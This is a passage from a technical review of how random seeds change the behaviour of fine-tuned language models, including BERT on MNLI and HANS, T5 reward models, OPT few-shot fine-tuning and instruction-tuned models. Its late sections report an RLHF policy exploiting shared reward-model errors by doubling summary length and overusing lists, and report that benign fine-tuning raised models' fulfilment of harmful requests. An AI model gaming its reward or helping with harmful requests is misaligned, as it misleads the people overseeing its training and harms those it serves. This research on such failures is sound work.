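Seed effects also make it hard to find examples on which a larger model does worse. In a comparison of one copy of each model, BERT-large was wrong and BERT-base right on 4.5% of MNLI examples. Two copies of BERT-base differ from each other about as much, so many of those errors could be due to the seed.

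Zhong and colleagues estimated this noise by forming two groups, each with half of the smaller models and half of the larger ones. Any difference in accuracy between the groups must come from chance. After subtracting this difference, they concluded that BERT-large was truly less accurate than BERT-mini on at least 4% of the MNLI examples, and less accurate than BERT-base on at least 1.2%.

On about 0.9% of the examples, BERT-mini was almost always right and BERT-large almost always wrong. One is the pair "He slowed." / "He stopped moving so quickly.", labelled entailment. Some of these cases are labelling errors. When a researcher checked a sample without knowing which group each example came from, 66% of the labels in this group were clearly correct, compared with 86% among other examples. The correctly labelled cases show that copies of a larger model can agree on a wrong answer that a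 smaller model avoids.

### Seed agreement in later models

Later work supports the finding that pretraining runs of larger models agree more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five pretraining runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability.

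The runs became more alike while they learned how common each word is, then less alike when they began to use context. Later, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they started. Predictions improved throughout, so models can get better on average while becoming less alike.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of the same five sizes on multiple-choice tests. The runs agreed only moderately in their answers. Cohen's kappa (a version of kappa for two sets of answers) peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled near 0.5. Neither study fine-tuned the models, so both bear only on the pretraining part of the split.

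In a 2025 study of fine-tuning, Zhou, Savova and Wang measured both total scores and single answers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on thirteen tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. They left out MNLI because they could not reproduce the published set-up. The table shows eight of the tasks, with disagreement averaged over the ten pairs of seeds.

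| Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67,349 | 95.7% | 0.71 | 1.9% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 104,743 | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| RTE (entailment), GLUE version | 2,490 | 84.0% | 0.47 | 7.2% |
| WiC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 5,428 | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
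| MultiRC (is an answer correct?) | 27,243 | 79.0% | 12.21 | 23.8% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 2,500 | 69.6% | 18.22 | 28.2% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 400 | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |

On BoolQ, the standard deviation was only a quarter of a point, but two copies disagreed on one question in twenty. Disagreement tended to be lower on tasks with more training examples, though the correlation between training size and consistency was modest (0.41).

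The largest spreads probably come from failed training runs. On MultiRC, recall (the share of correct answers that a copy labels as correct) had a mean of 68.24% and a standard deviation of 38.17 points. If one copy rejected every answer and the other four accepted about 85% of the correct ones, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly these, using the n − 1 formula. The two versions of RTE also suggest that the training recipe affects the spread. They have nearly the same number of training examples, but the SuperGLUE runs used twice the learning rate and varied almost forty times as much.

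Some published figures can't be right. On MRPC, the mean accuracy is 90.3%, but two copies are reported to both be right on only 52.3% of the examples. If each is right on about 90%, both must be right on at least 80%. On CB, a small entailment task, two copies are reported to disagree on 8.4% of the examples, but their mean accuracy of 98.8% allows at most 2.4%. The figures for BoolQ, QNLI and the GLUE version of RTE pass the same kind of check.

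The study confirms that RoBERTa-large's answers can change even when its scores stay steady. It did not vary model size, so it can't confirm or contradict the rise in fine-tuning variance that Zhong and colleagues found.

The same gap appears in other kinds of models. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) fine-tuned forty copies of T0, a language model trained to follow prompts, with LoRA and different seeds. Copies with similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions on tabular data. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, by contrast, only 6.2% of the items changed with the seed, and nine runs across three training set sizes all missed the same 18 items.

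### From ordinary examples to diagnostic sets

Zhong and colleagues' variance split covers test examples drawn in the same way as the training data. They also ran their MNLI models on HANS and a stress test, but did not publish the split for either.

High variance on single examples need not produce a large spread in total accuracy, because the spread also depends on the covariance between examples. BERT-large's fine-tuning variance of 0.043 would give total accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points if the answers to 60,000 examples varied independently, and up to 21 points if they all changed together.

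The extra disagreement on MNLI must also come mostly from examples that have little to do with the overlap shortcut. Even by Tu and colleagues' higher count, pairs that contradict the shortcut make up only 0.19% of the training data. If their share of the test set is similar, disagreement on all of them would add about 0.2 points, while total disagreement rises by 1.4 points from BERT-mini to BERT-large. The rise could come from unrelated borderline sentences, in which case it would not help predict results on HANS.

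The HANS results are also consistent with the MNLI results. From BERT-base to BERT-large, fine-tuning variance on MNLI stayed at 0.043, and the spread on HANS hardly changed in the ten-seed experiment by Zhou, Nie and colleagues. Models smaller than BERT-base have higher fine-tuning variance on MNLI, but they follow the shortcut so consistently that a similar trend couldn't show up on HANS.

The pretraining seed may also matter much more out of distribution than the MNLI results suggest. It accounts for only 14% of BERT-large's single-example variance on MNLI, but it accounted for most of the out-of-distribution variance in the experiment on city positions, which used much smaller models. Zhong and colleagues released their models' predictions, so researchers could estimate the pretraining seed's share of the variance on HANS without training new models.

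## T5 reward models and T5 tests of syntactic rules

Zhong and colleagues found that larger BERT models depend more on the fine-tuning seed, but only on in-distribution examples. An experiment with T5, a family of models from Google, suggests the same is true out of distribution. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained T5 models of three sizes to judge summaries and had each model pick the best of 64 summaries. Two copies of the smallest model that differed only in the fine-tuning seed picked the same summary 59% of the time, compared with 43% for two copies of the largest. The larger models still judged summaries better on average.

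### Training a reward model

T5 is a sequence-to-sequence model, with an encoder that processes one text and a decoder that generates another. During pretraining, it learns to restore missing stretches of text. Developers can fine-tune it as a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer.

The training data for a reward model usually consists of pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If r(x, a) is the score for answer a to prompt x, the model's probability that a person prefers a to b is

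σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that probability to 73%. Training raises the probability of the choices that people made. Only the difference between scores matters, so reward models trained with two different seeds could learn the same preferences even if one scores every answer to a prompt higher than the other does. To make scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

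Developers use reward models to improve another language model, called the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to generate answers that score highly. Both methods favour answers that may differ from anything in the preference data, so the reward model has to work out of distribution.

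Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of size and task. One task was to judge summaries of Reddit posts, and another was to judge an assistant's replies. A third was to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source, which the models learned from single labelled examples. The table shows their mean in-distribution accuracy, with the standard deviation in points.

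| Reward model | Weights | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| T5-large | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |

The mean rises with model size on every task. The standard deviation more than doubles on Reddit summaries and has no clear trend on the other two tasks. These standard deviations combine the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and each is calculated from only five pretrained models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the fine-tuning seed alone.

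### Agreement on the best answer

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the reward models out of distribution by measuring how often two of them picked the same answer from n candidates. Each task used the same policy for every reward model size. In each cell below, the figure before the slash is for pairs that share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, and the figure after it is for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

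| Reward model | Summaries, best of 2 | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 2 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 90.4% / 81.1% | 58.9% / 30.3% | 88.5% / 80.5% | 54.8% / 31.8% |
| T5-large | 88.6% / 78.0% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 87.4% / 81.0% | 50.6% / 32.4% |
| T5-XL | 85.9% / 78.1% | 43.3% / 26.2% | 86.0% / 81.2% | 46.6% / 34.5% |

Models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed agree less as they get larger. Their agreement falls from base to large and again from large to XL, on both tasks and for every number of candidates tested. When their pretraining seeds also differ, agreement changes little with size, falling slightly on summaries and rising slightly on replies.

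In the best-of-2 results, the fine-tuning seed's share of the variance rises from 51% for T5-base to 64% for T5-XL on summaries, and from 59% to 74% on replies, much as it rose with size for BERT on MNLI. This share is the disagreement rate for pairs of models that share a pretrained model, divided by the rate for pairs that don't. Disagreement rates can stand in for variances here because a choice between two candidates has only two outcomes, which makes the disagreement rate twice the variance, as it was for right and wrong answers in the BERT experiment.

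Picking a different answer matters less if the two answers are almost equally good, so Eisenstein and colleagues also scored each reward model's picks with the other reward models. By its own scores, the average T5-XL raised the reward of a summary from 0.67 to 2.88 by picking the best of 64. A copy with another fine-tuning seed scored the same picks at 2.63, so about 11% of the apparent gain disappeared, compared with under 6% for T5-base. On replies, the loss rose from 8% for T5-base to between 11% and 12% for T5-XL. Most of the improvement thus held across seeds, but the part specific to one seed grew with model size.

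Meanwhile, average quality improved with reward model size. Eisenstein and colleagues used a single, larger T5 reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy. It rated the chosen summary higher 68.5% of the time when T5-base had picked it, 79.2% for T5-large and 85.3% for T5-XL. It was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

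Agreement could have fallen partly because all three sizes used the same learning rate and batch size on both tasks, which may have suited the largest model less well. The published agreement rates also have no error bars. Each same-pretraining figure averages 50 pairs of reward models, but those pairs come from only five pretraining runs. The same five runs supplied the models for both tasks, so the tasks are not independent tests, though the consistent direction of the results makes chance a less likely explanation.

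### Divergence during optimisation

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the reward models are underspecified, because the models score alike in-distribution but diverge on the policy's outputs. The tables alone can't establish that contrast, because the in-distribution results are total scores and the out-of-distribution results are single choices. Reward models with similar total scores could already have disagreed on a large share of the preference data.

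A measurement made during RLHF is better evidence because it uses the same measure throughout. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when they let the policy move far from its starting point. It was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same one. Some of the fall may have occurred because the summaries became more alike during training and therefore harder to rank.

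Reward models with different seeds also shared some errors. RLHF against an average of five T5-large reward models with different pretraining seeds doubled the length of the summaries, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. In the assistant task, the share of replies written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about half. The same happened when the policy trained against three of the five reward models individually. Agreement between seeds therefore did not show that the reward models had learned what people wanted, just as nearly all the BERT copies agreed on wrong answers to some HANS sentences.

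### Two rules for forming a question

Unlike agreement rates between reward models, tests in which a model rewrites sentences can identify the rule it has learned, because different rules produce different sentences. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5 and similar models to turn statements into questions. A typical training example turns "Some xylophones have remembered my yak" into "Have some xylophones remembered my yak?"

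The example fits a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "have") to the front. It also fits the structural rule of English, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions from a test sentence such as "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten." The first auxiliary is "hasn't", but it belongs to the clause that describes the unicorn. The word-order rule therefore gives "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?" and the structural rule gives "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?" The first word of the question shows which rule the model used.

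Every model wrote at least 95% of the questions correctly on in-distribution English sentences. On the test sentences, small Transformers without pretraining chose the right auxiliary 7% of the time, averaged over ten runs, and otherwise nearly always followed the word-order rule. T5 chose correctly 87% of the time, and its multilingual version, mT5, did so 99% of the time. The preference came from pretraining rather than network size. When Mueller and colleagues randomised T5's weights and trained it on the same task for up to 500 epochs, its best accuracy was 48%.

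The pretraining text probably contained almost no direct demonstrations of the structural rule. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's training data and found 13 statements followed or preceded by the matching question. All 13 pairs also fit the word-order rule. They estimated that mT5's entire English training text contained about two examples that fit only one of the rules.

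For the pretrained models, Mueller and colleagues reported variation between stages of fine-tuning rather than between seeds. The multilingual version of BART, another sequence-to-sequence model, averaged 59% on the English questions over the course of fine-tuning but exceeded 90% at its best, even though it had learned the in-distribution task before the first measurement. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that this kind of instability depends on the seed. With some seeds, a model settled on either the word-order rule or the structural rule, while with others its out-of-distribution accuracy kept fluctuating. In-distribution accuracy was steady in all cases. A spread measured at the end of training can therefore include models that would have scored quite differently a few thousand steps earlier.

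### Depth, width and pretraining text

A larger model can have more layers (depth) or more numbers in each layer (width). Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, separated the effects of depth and width by fine-tuning public T5 models that differed in one dimension at a time. All were pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Accuracy on complete sentences rose with the number of weights at a slope of 0.70 when the added weights came from more layers, compared with 0.25 and 0.13 for two ways of widening the model. One deep, narrow model did as well on questions as a shallow, wide one that had more weights, and did significantly better at turning active sentences into passive ones.

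These results concern the mean, but Mueller and Linzen also pretrained smaller models on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each model with five seeds. The table gives the mean accuracy in choosing the auxiliary, the standard deviation in points and the normalised spread. The encoder and decoder each have the number of layers shown.

| Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
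|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small | 31 | 49%, 4, 0.08 | 8%, 1, about 0.04 |
| 4 | Small | 46 | 58%, 5, 0.10 | 35%, 8, 0.17 |
| 8 | Small | 75 | 73%, 4, 0.09 | 46%, 10, 0.20 |
| 16 | Small | 134 | 70%, 6, 0.13 | 48%, 8, 0.16 |
| 8 | Tiny | 23 | 62%, 6, 0.12 | 7%, 2, about 0.08 |
| 8 | Mini | 50 | 68%, 7, 0.15 | 35%, 8, 0.17 |
| 8 | Base | 157 | 61%, 7, 0.14 | 45%, 9, 0.18 |
| 8 | Large | 268 | 57%, 9, 0.18 | 26%, 9, 0.21 |

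The largest model has the highest normalised spread with both kinds of training text, and the two-layer model has the lowest. With five seeds per model, most of these differences could be chance. Among the models trained on speech to children, the largest standard deviation is at most 2.3 times the smallest, and a ratio of about 3.1 is needed for statistical significance. The models trained on Wikipedia differ more, but the biggest gaps involve models with means of 7% or 8%, where scores had little room to vary and rounding has a large effect.

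The table still shows no sign that larger models vary less across fine-tuning seeds. It is a weak test of well-trained large models, though, because 5 or 10 million words is very little text for 268 million weights. In the comparison of widths, mean accuracy peaked at 75 million weights and then fell. Each score is also an average over every fine-tuning stage that Mueller and Linzen tested, which smooths out swings within a run and probably makes the spread smaller than it would be at a single stage.

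The kind of pretraining text had a clearer effect on mean accuracy. The 8-layer small model reached 27% after pretraining on 100 million words of Wikipedia, 67% after the same amount of general web text, and 73% after only 5 million words of speech to children. With Wikipedia alone, it took a billion words to raise accuracy above 50%. Warstadt and colleagues had likewise found that RoBERTa needed a great deal of text before it usually preferred grammatical rules.

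The spread across seeds may have fallen too. The standard deviation was 8 points after pretraining on 100 million words of Wikipedia, and 4 points after pretraining on either web text or speech to children. The comparison between Wikipedia and speech to children needs no adjustment for floor and ceiling effects, because means of 27% and 73% are equally far from 50% and allow the same maximum spread. With five seeds, a twofold difference could still be chance, and each model comes from a single pretraining run.

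More text was not always better. The same architecture averaged 46% after pretraining on 10 million words of Wikipedia, but only 27% after 100 million. Both models trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, so the larger corpus provided more varied text but no additional training. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of pretraining for longer.

### T5 on HANS

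Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, come closest to repeating the encoder experiments with T5. They fine-tuned 19 models, including five sizes of T5 from 60 million to 11 billion weights, on MNLI and other datasets with three seeds each. Their tests included HANS. They report averages across the seeds, not the spread, and three seeds would reveal only a very large change in spread anyway.

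Mean accuracy also left room for improvement. Among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, the best score was 98.9% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, but only 71.2% on the constituent part and 70.3% on the subsequence part. The paper also lists 98.9% as the best score on HANS as a whole, which can't be right because the three parts are equally large and their best scores average 80.1%. Changing the training data helped more than one might infer from these scores. Gupta and colleagues trained a T5 with 11 billion weights on WANLI, a higher-quality set of sentence pairs, and it had no large drop on any part of HANS, although its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%.

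The T5 evidence on whether size reduces the spread across seeds on HANS is therefore indirect. The better-controlled comparison of sizes comes from the reward models, where the fine-tuning seed mattered more in the larger models. But that comparison measures whether reward models agree on the best answer, and two of them can disagree without having learned different rules of the kind that HANS tests for.

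## OPT models up to 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on few examples

The T5 results on HANS are averages over three seeds, so they don't show whether runs of a large model agree. Mosbach and colleagues published a better test in 2023, with ten runs at each of seven model sizes. Their largest model had 30 billion parameters, about 85 times as many as RoBERTa-large. Mean accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS rose from about 50% for the smallest model to as much as 67% for the largest. The runs still varied considerably, and the paper reports no narrowing at the largest sizes. But changing the seed also changed the training examples, so the variation may have little to do with the randomness that made the hundred copies of BERT-base differ.

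OPT is a family of language models from Meta that generate text by predicting the next word. Mosbach and colleagues used prompt-based fine-tuning (they call it pattern-based), in which the model answers "Yes" or "No" without a new classifier head. They compared it with in-context learning, which puts labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Seven sizes and three tasks

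The OPT models range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and all were pretrained on the same text. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned each size on 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples, with equal numbers of each label. For every size and number of examples, they drew ten training sets. They trained every model for 40 epochs at the same learning rate.

| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
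|---|---|---|
| MNLI without its neutral pairs | Lexical-overlap part of HANS | 50% |
| RTE, a smaller entailment task | Lexical-overlap part of HANS | 50% |
| QQP question pairs | PAWS questions with reordered words | 71.8% |

These HANS scores cover both halves of the test, so a model that always follows the shortcut would again score 50%. It is doubtful here to assume near-perfect accuracy on the entailment half, because a model fine-tuned on 16 examples may still reject many true entailments.

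The QQP runs provide little evidence about variation across seeds, because most of the models had not learned the task. With 16 examples, only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models scored higher on QQP itself than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

### Mean accuracy by size

The paper reports the mean HANS accuracy of fine-tuned models only as a difference from in-context learning. With in-context learning, the 30-billion-parameter model had a mean HANS accuracy of 60.5% with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. Adding the differences to these figures gives the fine-tuned means to within about a point. The table shows these means for 16 training examples and two ways of choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

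| Weights | RTE, best checkpoint on RTE | RTE, best checkpoint on HANS | MNLI, best checkpoint on MNLI | MNLI, best checkpoint on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| 350 million | 51% | 52% | 50% | 51% |
| 1.3 billion | 52% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| 2.7 billion | 53% | 61% | 51% | 55% |
| 6.7 billion | 62% | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 64% | 68% | 61% | 65% |
| 30 billion | 59% | 66% | 57% | 67% |

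When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by in-distribution score, the models with up to 2.7 billion parameters stayed within about 3 points of the shortcut score. The mean score rose by about 9 points at 6.7 billion parameters. On both tasks it was 4 or 5 points lower at 30 billion than at 13 billion, but with only ten runs per group, that difference could be chance.

With more training examples, the smallest models improved in-distribution but still did poorly on HANS, while the larger ones improved on both. Utama and colleagues (2021) had found that encoders relied more on shortcuts when given more examples. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, since the earlier work used RoBERTa-large.

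On RTE with 16 examples, larger models also did better when fine-tuned with LoRA or with a new classifier head. LoRA gave very similar scores to training all the weights, while the new head gave worse scores overall. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights showed the same trend. Their mean score on HANS rose by about 9 points from the smallest model to the largest, whichever way Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint.

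### Choosing the checkpoint

The two ways of choosing a checkpoint apply to the same runs, so the gap in HANS accuracy between them shows how much that accuracy changed within a run. The gap was only about 1 point for the two smallest OPT models. For the largest, it was about 10 points on MNLI and 7 or 8 on RTE. So at some point in a typical run, the largest model did much better on HANS than it did at its best in-distribution checkpoint.

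For the largest model trained on MNLI, choosing checkpoints by HANS score raised HANS accuracy from 57% to 67% but lowered mean in-distribution accuracy from about 65% to 61%. Someone who saw only the in-distribution scores would have chosen the checkpoint that did worse on HANS.

However, the gap did not grow steadily with model size. It was 8 or 9 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE, but only 3 or 4 points at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, the gap was widest for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, at about 8 points, and was only about 3 points for the largest model. These results show neither that larger models settle on a rule more reliably during training nor that instability generally rises with size.

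Choosing a checkpoint by its HANS score also inflates the result, because it picks the highest point of a fluctuating score and reports accuracy on the same test. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this method is unrealistic, since anyone with that much out-of-distribution data could train on it, so they tested whether a small sample would be enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 128 examples, accuracy on 50 random HANS examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set over the course of training.

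Such a close match is surprising for 50 examples. If the answers were independent, accuracy on 50 examples would have a standard deviation of about 7 points by chance alone when the true accuracy is 50%. The high correlation suggests that many answers changed together as a run switched from one rule to another, as the covariance between examples suggested for BERT. Some of these runs changed sharply after about 75 of their 160 training steps, so stopping a little earlier or later could have changed the result as much as using a new seed.

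### Limits on the spread at each size

*Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models* (Mosbach, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, plots HANS accuracy throughout training for five OPT sizes from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters. With 128 examples, accuracy varied considerably both between seeds and during fine-tuning. Neither the thesis chapter nor the paper gives standard deviations, so comparing the spread across sizes directly would mean relying on the plotted points. The printed means and maxima for 16 examples do constrain the spread, however.

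A model fine-tuned on MNLI can score 50% by always answering "Yes", so the best checkpoint of each run should score at least about that much. The smallest model averages 51% over ten runs, so its standard deviation can be at most about 3 points, which would require one run at 60% and nine at 50%. The largest model averages 67%, so by the same reasoning its standard deviation could be anywhere from 0 to 24 points.

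For in-context learning with the largest model and MNLI examples, Mosbach and colleagues report a mean of 56.7% on HANS over ten runs and a best score of 72.3%. The sample standard deviation must be at least 5.5 points, which is what it would be if the other nine runs all had the same score. It was probably higher, because four of the ten runs generalised well. If the other six scored 50%, the standard deviation was about 9 points.

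The normalised spread is calculated as if scores could vary most when their mean is 50%, but 50% is the floor, because every run that always follows the shortcut gets exactly that score. The last column corrects for this by rescaling accuracy so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1.

| Model, with 16 MNLI examples | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Normalised spread | Normalised spread after rescaling |
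|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights, fine-tuned | 51% | 0 to 3 | 0 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 30 billion weights, fine-tuned | 67% | 0 to 24 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 30 billion weights, in-context learning | 56.7% | At least 5.5, probably about 9 | At least 0.11, probably about 0.18 | At least 0.32, probably about 0.5 |

Almost none of the smallest model's runs rose above the floor, so their scores had to be similar. That similarity is weak evidence of stability. After rescaling, their normalised spread could be anywhere from zero to nearly as high as the largest model's with in-context learning. The fine-tuned models can't be ranked from these limits. With in-context learning, some runs of the largest model generalised well and others stayed close to the shortcut score, so 30 billion parameters were not enough to make the outcome stable.

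That result also depended on where the examples came from. With RTE examples in the prompt, the same model averaged 60.5% on HANS and its best run reached 65.4%, so the standard deviation could be as low as 1.7 points.

### Which examples the seed picked

Let D be the training set that the seed picked, r the remaining randomness in training and x the HANS score. The variance across runs then has two parts:

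Var(x) = Var_D(E_r[x]) + E_D(Var_r[x]).

The first part of the total variance is the variation between training sets, after averaging over the remaining randomness. The second is the variation between runs on the same training set. The hundred BERT copies all trained on the same MNLI data, so they differed only in this second way. Each OPT run had its own training set, so its results can't be used to separate the two parts. That would require several runs on each set, as when Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained BERT five times to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

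In-context learning involves no training, so it has no random starting values or dropout. The ten runs differed only in the examples in the prompt and their order, which alone produced a standard deviation of at least 5.5 points. Fine-tuning may respond differently to the choice of examples, but a similar spread among fine-tuned models would not be evidence that other sources of randomness mattered.

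With 16 examples, fine-tuning also lacked both sources of randomness that the BERT experiment varied. There was no new classifier head, and Mosbach and colleagues used a batch size of 32, so every training step used all 16 examples and their order made essentially no difference. Only the choice of examples and possibly dropout could differ between runs. With 128 examples, each epoch had four batches, so order could matter, but the order still changed along with the training set.

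The choice of examples could affect the learned rule because MNLI has few counterexamples to the overlap shortcut. Without the neutral pairs, a training set of 16 contains eight contradictions, drawn from about 131,000. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs against the shortcut. Even if all of them were contradictions, only about 4% of sets of 16 and 30% of sets of 128 would include any. With the lower count of 261 pairs, the figures would be about 2% and 12%. At 128 examples, then, perhaps one to three of the ten seeds produced a training set with direct evidence against the shortcut, whereas every BERT copy was trained on the same counterexamples.

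Counterexamples in the training data are also unlikely to explain the larger models' scores after training on 16 MNLI pairs. Given these counts, almost none of their training sets would have contained one, yet the mean score rose well above 50%. Tu and colleagues found that encoders, including RoBERTa-large, scored near chance on HANS when the training data lacked counterexamples. The OPT models may have done better because they are larger, or because their much shorter training gave them little opportunity to learn the shortcut.

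Unlike the BERT runs, the OPT runs also varied considerably in-distribution. The hundred BERT copies had almost equal MNLI scores, so their differences on HANS fit the definition of underspecification. An OPT run that does badly on HANS may have learned less about entailment from its 16 examples. Even if larger models varied less here, that could be because they learn the task more reliably from little data, rather than because they agree more often on which rule to use.

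### Later comparisons of the two methods

Mosbach and colleagues mainly set out to compare how well fine-tuning and in-context learning generalise. They found that fine-tuning did at least as well out of distribution when both methods used the same model and the same number of examples. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) later found, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly when both methods have the same information. Their tests included reversals, in which a model learns a relation in one direction and has to use it in the other. Adding inferences the model had made in context to the fine-tuning data improved generalisation from fine-tuning.

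*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Fine-tuning did better in-distribution for most models, but the two methods were almost equal on increasingly different languages. In-context results also varied substantially between models of the same family. Both studies concern average generalisation, and their tests don't measure reliance on word overlap, so they neither confirm nor contradict the OPT results on HANS.

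## Instruction-tuned models: harmful answers and cognitive biases across seeds

An instruction-tuned model is a language model trained further to follow written requests, like the models behind chatbots. Research on how such models vary across fine-tuning seeds mostly measures behaviour that the fine-tuning data don't address, such as whether a model helps with a harmful request or whether an irrelevant number affects its answers. It rarely uses HANS. The results show that models with 1 to 36 billion weights can still differ considerably from seed to seed. But the main experiments don't repeat the same fine-tuning at several sizes of one model, so they can't show whether the spread shrinks with size.

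### HANS scores of current models

Models much larger than BERT still make the mistakes that HANS tests for. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with LoRA on a small part of MNLI. The models scored 92.0% and 92.8% on MNLI, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailment half of HANS. Both scored above 99% on the entailment half, so nearly all their errors followed the shortcut. Their overall HANS scores, 69.6% and 72.2%, are lower than those of RoBERTa-large in the experiments from 2020 and 2021. But RoBERTa-large was trained on the full MNLI training set, which gave it more counterexamples to learn from.

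Gao and colleagues used three seeds but did not report the spread on HANS. Means of 39% and 45% allow nearly the maximum variation, so the seeds could have differed widely.

GPT-4o does better, even though it was not fine-tuned on MNLI. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, gave it the sentence pairs with no worked examples and measured 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. When they added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the HANS score rose to 87%, but the MNLI score fell to 75% because GPT-4o answered "no" more often in general. A higher HANS score can therefore reflect more "no" answers rather than a better grasp of word order.

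Newer models also keep part of their MNLI accuracy when the sentences are incomplete. When *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from the test pairs, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%, compared with 72% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. The models could be using shortcuts or could have memorised the public test set, but sometimes the remaining words are enough to infer the answer legitimately.

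Each of these hosted models was a single model rather than a set of fine-tuned copies, so their scores don't measure variation across seeds. Newer models may well score closer to 100% on HANS, which would leave little room for scores to vary between copies. Such scores would show that every copy handles word order correctly, but the copies could still respond differently in situations where the training data don't determine the response.

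In AmbiMath, another test from Gao and colleagues, the answer to every training example is both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, so the training data don't favor either rule. In the test examples, the two rules give different answers. For 17 and 5, the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% when the first rule counted as correct and 34.7% when the second did.

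If these figures are averages over three seeds, they have two possible explanations. Each copy could have mixed the rules, or two copies could have followed the first rule almost every time while the third always followed the second. Gao and colleagues don't give the scores by seed. They found that training the model with a written hint about which number matters, and against a misleading hint, raised accuracy to between 96.3% and 100%. The model could learn either rule, but the examples alone did not determine which one it learned.

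### Harmful answers after harmless training

Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, so they also leave open how a model should respond to one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much the response depends on the seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related examples. For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, they trained five copies with LoRA for five epochs.

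The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils, as judged by another language model. The requests cover 44 categories, from insults to help with crimes. Fine-tuning on harmless data still raised the average score substantially in all four groups.

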